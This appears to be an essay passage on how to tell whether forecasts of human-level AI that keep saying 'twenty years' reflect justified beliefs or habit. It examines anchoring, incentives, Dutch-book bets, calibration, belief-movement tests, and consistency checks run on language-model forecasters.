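AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives a reason why the law might fail for AI and still hold for uploading. If people adjust their predictions because they want to avoid death, the effect should be strongest for technologies that would save them. Uploading would do so directly, and the Singularity might too, since the people Maes had in mind thought a superhuman AI would quickly work out how to upload everybody. Human-level AI by itself would not save anyone, and many researchers think it could kill people instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 57.8% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

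People who hope for great benefits from AI might expect it sooner, even if their survival is not at stake. AI Impacts suggested checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also give earlier dates. Zhang and colleagues tested this and found almost no relationship (a coefficient of −0.028 with a standard error of 0.123). A respondent can think AI will be good for humanity without expecting to benefit personally, so this tests general optimism better than it tests the wish to survive.

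Maes suggested that women might feel less need for immortality in silicon, because pregnancy and birth give them a more physical experience of making a copy of themselves. If so, and if wanting immortality leads people to predict earlier dates, men should expect AI sooner than women. In both surveys of researchers, women predicted shorter waits than men, but the differences were not statistically significant and few respondents were women (about 9% in 2019).

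*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists that asked about uploading itself. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that someone would have emulated a whole human brain on a computer by about 2075, and a 50% chance by about 2125, which is too late for practically all of the respondents. The survey also asked for the probability that a brain preserved with the best existing method would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Older respondents tended to give lower probabilities (a correlation of −0.23), although they might be expected to have more urgent reasons to hope for a high one.

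These neuroscientists are a very different group from the one Maes studied. She looked for people who had publicly predicted uploading, and someone who expects it in 2125 has less reason to campaign for it. A collection of enthusiasts will therefore include many people who expect to live to see it, even if none of them adjusted a date to fit their own lifespan. This selection can explain why their predicted dates fall within their expected lifetimes, but not why the dates would match their seventieth birthdays. If Brooks remembered the plot correctly, something besides selection affected the dates.

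People who hope to survive can also look to *cryonics*, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Anyone who trusts it can expect uploading in 2125 and still hope to benefit, so their wish to survive need not affect the date they predict. It could instead make them overestimate the chance that cryonics works. Here too, older people were less optimistic, the opposite of what we would expect if wishful thinking simply grew as death approached. In a 2014 survey of the LessWrong website's readers, summarised in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*, those over 26 gave a median chance of 7% that an average frozen person would be revived, while those under 26 gave 12%. But the median age was 26, so few of the older group can have been close to death.

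## Telling a justified constant from habit or motive

A forecaster with a memoryless belief and one who says "twenty years" out of habit give the same answer when asked for a date. To tell them apart, we have to ask for something besides the date, or change a detail of the question that shouldn't affect the answer. Which detail to change depends on where a habitual "twenty" might come from.

### Anchors, incentives and copying

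People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, and it affects estimates of dates too. Chapman and Johnson (1999) describe an experiment in which Russo and Schoemaker asked college-educated people to add 400 to the last three digits of their telephone number and treat the result as a year. The respondents considered whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe (in 451) came before or after that year, and then guessed when it happened. Their guesses strongly followed their telephone numbers.

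*Bayes Factors show evidence against systematic relationships between the anchoring effect* reports a similar experiment. People who first saw an early date put Einstein's emigration in 1913 on average, and people who first saw a late date put it in 1927. For Leonardo da Vinci's birth, the averages were 1487 and 1616. The gap was larger for Leonardo, at 129 years compared with 14 for Einstein, probably because most people know less about the fifteenth century. If anchors have more effect when people know less, they should strongly affect predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, although these experiments used only past events.

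Anchoring on an earlier prediction keeps the waiting time constant only if forecasters anchor on its waiting time rather than its date. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that machines would do fairly well at his test by 2000, a round date that was also a round fifty years away. In 1975, someone anchored on his date would have predicted a wait of twenty-five years, while someone anchored on his waiting time would have predicted fifty years, or 2025. A preference for round numbers likewise keeps the wait constant only if forecasters round the number of years rather than the calendar year.

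Surveys also supply anchors, as when Michie's answer options jumped from 20 years to 50. Later surveys of AI researchers provide a better test of how the question affects the answer because they assigned its form at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a certain probability, and the other half gave its probability by a certain year. Grace and colleagues point out that the two forms are logically equivalent, but researchers answer them differently. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that people who were asked for years gave waits 57% shorter than people who were asked for probabilities, so a group whose probabilities implied a wait of 40 years would say about 17 if asked for years.

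So the form of a question can move the expected date of human-level AI by decades. It could also produce a constant wait if people mostly choose from the numbers they are offered and every survey offers the same ones. We could test this by giving randomly chosen groups different options, such as 10, 20 and 40 years or 15, 30 and 60. A form that only shortened every answer by 57% wouldn't produce a constant wait, because the answers would still change when opinions did.

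The incentive explanation assumes forecasters choose their dates deliberately, or at least respond to rewards. In the version Armstrong and Sotala describe, forecasters get credit for working on something that will soon matter, but nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. If avoiding refutation were the main motive, a researcher with thirty years left to work should predict a longer wait than one with five. The database shows almost no relation between age and waiting time, which is evidence against this motive acting alone, but not against a general liking for exciting dates. AI Impacts considers the evidence for the incentive explanation weak.

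Incentives can also lead forecasters to give dates that are too early. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) study forecasters who are rewarded when the event happens. A forecaster who correctly predicts a volcanic eruption next year gets attention next year, while one who correctly predicts no eruption for twenty years has to wait twenty years for it. Hoga and Lehmann prove that forecasters who prefer earlier rewards do best by overstating the chance of an early event, even under a scoring rule that would otherwise reward honesty.

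Under their formula, a forecaster can gain by reporting a constant waiting time shorter than the one they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the wait is memoryless with a median of 50 years, and values a reward 2.1% less for each year of delay. The most rewarding forecast to report is then also memoryless, but with a median of 20 years. The forecaster would keep saying "twenty years" until the machine arrived, and the reported probabilities would be perfectly consistent with one another. Tests of coherence therefore can't detect this kind of dishonesty, though a record of many forecasts might.

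People may also say "twenty years" because others do. That can be sensible if the others know more, but someone who copies an old waiting time without subtracting the years since then moves the date without a reason. If people copy, their forecasts should resemble those of their friends and those they read, and groups with little contact should settle on different numbers. An experimenter could test for this by showing each respondent an earlier forecast drawn at random from a wide range. Respondents who know that the draw was random, as with the telephone digits, have no good reason to follow it.

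### Asking about the next five years

The simplest test is to ask for the chance that human-level AI arrives within five years. If the median wait is always 20 years, the answer has to be about 16%, as the earlier table showed.

A much lower answer is inconsistent with a forecast of twenty years. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 1% chance of arriving in the next five years, and expects to repeat that answer every five years until it arrives. The chance that it doesn't arrive in four such periods is 0.99⁴, or 96%. The forecaster has therefore given it a 4% chance of arriving within twenty years, when "twenty years" was supposed to mean 50%. Someone who always says "practically zero" for the next five years is committed to thinking that human-level AI will practically never arrive.

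A forecaster who is waiting for a visible sign can escape this, because their probability for the next five years will rise once the sign appears. It therefore also helps to ask what the sign is and what the forecaster will say in five years if it still hasn't appeared. A forecaster who can't name a sign, yet gives human-level AI almost no chance of arriving in the next five years, probably doesn't hold a belief that would justify the constant.

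An answer somewhat below 16% is weaker evidence, because the test switches from asking for a year to asking for a probability. If the gap that Zhang and colleagues found applied to one person, someone whose median was 20 years when asked for a year would have a median of about 47 years when asked for probabilities. A memoryless forecaster with a 47-year median would give a 7% chance of arrival within five years. So an answer of 7% could come entirely from the form of the question, while 1% is harder to explain that way. We can avoid most of the problem by asking only for probabilities, at several deadlines, and comparing the answers with the same table.

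The surveys of AI researchers don't allow this comparison for individuals, because each participant saw only one form of the questions. A person can also pass this test just by knowing the formula. But most people who say "twenty years" in an interview have probably never worked out what that implies for the next five, so the question is still useful.

### Betting against a repeated forecast

Suppose a forecaster says "twenty years, give or take five" in year 0 and repeats this in year 10. We can read each forecast as a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, the first centred on year 20 and the second on year 30. The chance of arrival by year 25 is 84% under the first forecast and 16% under the second.

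The passage of time can't justify the change. The first forecast gave a 98% chance that no machine would exist by year 10, so reaching year 10 without one should barely change the forecast. A forecaster who learned nothing else should still put the chance of a machine arriving by year 25 at about 84%.

A bettor who knows that the forecaster will repeat the forecast can profit. In year 0, the bettor sells the forecaster a ticket that pays $100 if the machine arrives by year 25, for $84, which the forecaster thinks is fair. If there is no machine by year 10, the forecaster values the ticket at only $16, so the bettor buys it back at that price and has gained $68 whatever happens afterwards.

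The bettor would still lose $16 if the machine arrived in the first ten years. To remove this risk, the bettor also buys a second ticket from the forecaster in year 0, which pays $84 if the machine arrives by year 10. The forecaster considers that 2.3% likely, so the fair price is about $2. The table shows the bettor's gains and losses.

| | Machine arrives by year 10 | No machine by year 10 |
|---|---|---|
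| Sells the $100 ticket in year 0 | +$84 | +$84 |
| Buys the $84 ticket in year 0 | −$2 | −$2 |
| Pays on the $100 ticket | −$100 | |
| Collects on the $84 ticket | +$84 | |
| Buys back the $100 ticket in year 10 | | −$16 |
| Total | +$66 | +$66 |

The forecaster loses $66 either way, after agreeing to three bets that each seemed fair at the time. (Interest would only help the bettor, who receives most of the money at the start.) Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

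The bettor can't exploit a memoryless forecaster with a constant median of 20 years in this way. In year 0, that forecaster gives a 58% chance of arrival by year 25. In year 10, if human-level AI hasn't arrived, the forecaster gives a 41% chance. The bettor could again sell at the higher price and buy back at the lower one. But this forecaster gives a 29% chance of arrival in the first ten years, so the second ticket would cost $17, which uses up the whole gain.

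The argument depends on the bettor foreseeing the change. If the forecaster moved from 84% to 16% because a promising line of research collapsed, nobody could have foreseen it in year 0. Even so, a coherent forecaster can't expect such collapses very often. The probability they expect to hold later, on average, must equal the 84% they hold now. Since it can't rise above 100%, the chance of a fall to 16% can't be more than about 19%. The chance of such a fall three decades in a row, each time with a new deadline 25 years ahead, is below 1%, so if it happens we have good reason to think that the forecaster is repeating a phrase.

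The bets also show only that the two forecasts conflict, not whether the mistake was in year 0 or year 10. If two different people made the forecasts, the bets don't count against either of them.

We can use this idea without waiting ten years by asking the forecaster today for the chance that AI arrives by year 25, the chance that it arrives by year 10, and the chance that it arrives by year 25 if it has not arrived by year 10. If the answers are 84%, 2% and 16%, they conflict, because the last two imply only an 18% chance of arrival by year 25. A forecaster who notices the conflict may correct one of the numbers, and we can learn something about what they believe from which one they correct.

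### What happened in the meantime

If a forecaster repeats "twenty years" a decade later, we can also ask what they learned in that decade to justify moving the date ten years later. A memoryless forecaster needs no new evidence, but the forecaster who said "give or take five" needs strong evidence. After ten years without a machine, the original forecast implies odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of arrival by year 25, while the repeated forecast implies about 5 to 1 against. To justify the change, the decade's events must have been about 27 times as likely if the machine was coming after year 25 as if it was coming before.

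That is a demanding standard, and encouraging events make it harder to meet. If successes in AI research during the decade should have doubled the odds, the disappointments must offset that doubling too, which raises the required factor to about 55.

To justify a constant wait, the news must also concern events since the first forecast. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil expected medicine to be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year "within ten years". In 2016 he gave 2029 as the date for much the same milestone, so the wait had grown from ten years to thirteen. He had written in 2001 that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year per year, although the worldwide figure was nearer 0.3. Someone who later noticed the lower figure would be right to postpone the date, but they would be correcting the first forecast rather than responding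 to later events.

People can easily find reasons for a forecast afterwards, so the test works best with notes written at the time, such as those Kokotajlo published with his revisions. Even honest forecasters may misjudge new evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports, based on an experiment and data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

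A single year without human-level AI is very weak evidence for a longer wait, because it is only about 2% more likely if the median wait is 50 years than if it is 20. Someone who overreacts to it will lengthen their forecast too quickly, so overreaction doesn't explain why a forecast would stay the same. A more plausible cause is that forecasters don't treat an uneventful year as evidence at all. It would help to ask them how their forecast would have changed if they had spent the past ten years cut off from all news.

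### Calibration across many technologies

We could test whether forecasters have the right hazard by looking at many technologies, but not by looking at just one. If experts give a median wait of 20 years for each of many technologies, and they are right, about half of the technologies should arrive within 20 years. Forecasters whose probabilities match the frequency of events in this way are *calibrated*.

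With twenty unrelated technologies, we would expect ten arrivals, and six to fourteen would be consistent with good calibration at the usual 5% standard. If the experts were so overconfident that only a quarter of such technologies arrived in time, we would detect the overconfidence about 62% of the time with twenty technologies and about 90% of the time with forty.

Forecasts for earlier deadlines can show what kind of belief lies behind a twenty-year median. Of a hundred technologies with memoryless waits and that median, about 16 should arrive in the first five years and 29 in the first ten. If "twenty years, give or take five" is right, almost none should arrive in the first five years and only about two in the first ten. Both sets of forecasts could be perfectly calibrated at twenty years, because both give each technology a 50% chance of arriving by then.

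The test takes twenty years. Using old predictions could shorten the wait, but the list must include technologies that arrived and have since become ordinary. Technologies also depend on one another, so forty forecasts that all assume cheaper computer chips provide far less evidence than forty independent ones. Grading is also difficult. Scores for Kurzweil's long-range predictions have ranged from 7% to the 86% he claims, depending largely on how strictly people read them.

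The best large data set covers shorter periods. Hoga and Lehmann examined 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had to be settled by August 2024. They separated events with a scheduled date, such as an election result, from events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as the dissolution of a parliament. Among 202 forecasters, after a forecast of 25%, scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and unscheduled events 17.1%. The difference remained when Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's two sets of forecasts.

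Human-level AI is an unscheduled event, so this is some reason to expect its forecast dates to be too early. Hoga and Lehmann attribute the difference to impatience, because Metaculus awards points soon after an event happens. That may be part of it, but for impatience alone to explain the gap, forecasters would have to value a point awarded when the event happens at about 1.5 times a point awarded at the deadline. This seems like a lot for reputation points unless the deadline is years away. People may also expect things to change sooner than they do, with or without a reward. Either bias would make the forecast wait too short, but wouldn't by itself keep it constant.

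### How much a forecast should move

A forecaster who keeps changing a probability should be learning something, and so should end up more certain on average. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this idea into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, which can be applied without knowing the evidence. The uncertainty of a forecast with probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a coherent forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

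Their example is the probability that two coin tosses both come up heads. It starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to zero and the movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two results of the first toss are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

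In general, if the probability changes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). A coherent forecaster's next probability is on average equal to the current one, so p − q averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

Applying this to human-level AI requires a fixed deadline, because "within the next twenty years" refers to a different period each time, and someone who always gives it 50% shows no movement. For a forecaster who says "twenty years, give or take five" in years 0, 10 and 20, the chance of arrival by year 25 goes from 84% to 16% to about 0.1%. The movement is 0.49, whereas the initial uncertainty was 0.13. A coherent forecaster would show that much movement at most 27% of the time, so one such series is suspicious but not conclusive. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main statistical test only when the total movement is at least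 3, which would take seven series like this one.

The memoryless forecaster has the opposite problem. With a constant median of 20 years, the initial uncertainty about arrival by year 25 is 0.24. If the forecaster gives a new probability every five years and the machine never comes, the movement is only 0.07, because most of the expected movement comes from the futures in which the machine arrives and the probability jumps to 100%. Augenblick and Rabin give the similar example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, and if he never makes one, the total movement is tiny. They conclude that too little movement in a single series can't show that a forecaster is irrational. So if we apply the test only to technologies that haven't arrived, we may wrongly accuse good forecasters of being stubborn.

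Most forecasters give a date instead of a probability, which makes testing harder. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could be very likely for some coherent forecaster if we know nothing about the range of possible outcomes. But arrival dates have a known lower limit, because a future arrival can't be in the past. If a coherent forecaster's expected date is 1990 when asked in 1970, and 2010 when asked in 1990, they can have given that change at most a 50% chance in 1970. With a higher chance, their average in 1970 would have been later than 1990 even if AI arrived immediately in every other case. Three such 20-year delays in sixty years have at most a 1 in 8 chance, however the forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates.

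The test is much stronger if forecasters also say how uncertain they are, because the expected squared movement of the forecast date has to equal the expected fall in its variance. A forecast of "give or take five years" has a variance of 25, but a ten-year slip adds 100 to the squared movement. A memoryless forecast with a median of 20 years has a variance of about 830, so a ten-year slip is unremarkable.

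Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Random errors can add movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculated that the errors would have to be implausibly large to account for the 20%. People whose probabilities moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a personal habit. Prices in a large sports betting market were close to the theoretical balance once Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid fluctuations.

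### Putting the questions to language models

Language models now make forecasts too, and some of these tests are easier to run on them than on people. A person who said "twenty years" last time remembers it and may want to seem consistent. We can ask a model the same question in separate conversations, each with a different stated date and none containing its other answers.

We could give a model only the news up to 2005, 2015 or 2025 and ask each time when human-level AI will arrive. If the wait stays at twenty years whatever the evidence, and the model gives a near-zero chance of arrival in the next five years, it has probably learned the phrase "twenty years" from its training text. But the training data of a model trained in 2026 includes evidence that no such machine arrived in 2010, whatever date we tell it. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026)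 avoided such leaks by testing GPT-5.1 on questions released after its training data ended and by excluding later news. That leaves only a few months of usable dates, too few to see whether a twenty-year forecast stays constant.

Hypothetical future dates work better, because no training text can contain the answer. We could ask a model the three questions from the betting example: the chance of human-level AI by 2052, by 2037, and by 2052 if it hasn't arrived by 2037. The same arithmetic applies to the answers. We could also change the stated date and keep the evidence the same, to see whether the predicted date moves with it.

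If we also change the evidence, we need to know whether the model can weigh it. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared DeepSeek R1 models that saw only the latest news item with ones that saw every item in order. Seeing the full history didn't bring the models' revisions closer to those of human forecasters, and often made them worse. The models changed their forecasts in response to minor fluctuations even when the human forecasters didn't. A shift in a model's forecast between two evidence dates may therefore be noise.

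The offsetting-news test also requires careful questioning. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that when researchers asked a model directly how strongly some evidence favoured one outcome over the other, it overstated the strength and often got the direction wrong. The model did better when it separately scored how well the evidence fitted each outcome. It would be sensible to question people this way too.

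*Consistency checks* compare a model's answers with one another, so they can reveal errors before we know the outcome. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use the example of a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. The model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through it. If the model gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

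"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest. Each model gave predictions for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. GPT-3.5-turbo's predictions seriously violated the required direction on 42% of the 50 questions, and GPT-4's did so on 16%. Both models did worse on a check of conditional probabilities, failing seriously in 69% and 59% of cases respectively. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are a starting point for comparison and don't describe current systems.

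In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten rules and measured each violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee against the model. They counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving two opposite outcomes a total probability of 110%. The forecaster in the betting example broke the rule they call ExpEvidence, which requires the probability of an event to equal the average of its probabilities if some other event does happen and if it doesn't, weighted by how likely each case is. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 47% of questions taken from forecasting sites.

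More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened. On questions from forecasting sites, violations of a conditional-probability rule had a correlation of 0.92 with this error. ExpEvidence, the rule closest to our problem, was a poor guide to accuracy by this measure, with a correlation of only 0.20 on those questions and −0.11 on questions based on news articles. The general pattern may arise partly because better models do well at everything. Paleka and colleagues also prepared 3,000 checks on questions that will be settled by 2028, so that researchers can compare consistency now with accuracy later.

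*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines a model that keeps adding its own answers to the text it reads, and requires that its beliefs form a *martingale* as it does this, meaning a sequence whose expected next value is always the current one. The betting example and the movement test rely on the same property. The model receives no outside information, so a predictable drift can't be a response to news. But the steps are successive answers, not years, so a model could pass this test and still repeat "twenty years" when the stated date changes.

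Researchers can also make forecasts consistent without necessarily making them more accurate, so consistency by itself proves little. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 still broke rules for nested events, such as by giving a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%. One method, which used another language model to reconcile the forecasts, removed every violation they measured but made the Brier score about 4% worse. Their own method, which trained a small model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts, removed 82 to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the score by about 9%. Earlier, Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove inconsistencies that would guarantee a bettor a profit, but found no reliable gain in accuracy. They also note that a model can pass several of their checks by answering 50% to every question.

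A forecast of human-level AI can be wrong in the same way. One model's forecasts could have a constant median wait of 20 years and another's a constant median wait of 200, and both sets could be consistent across every deadline and condition. The first implies a 16% chance of arrival within five years and the second 1.7%. Consistency checks can't show which is right, because each set of forecasts describes a possible world.
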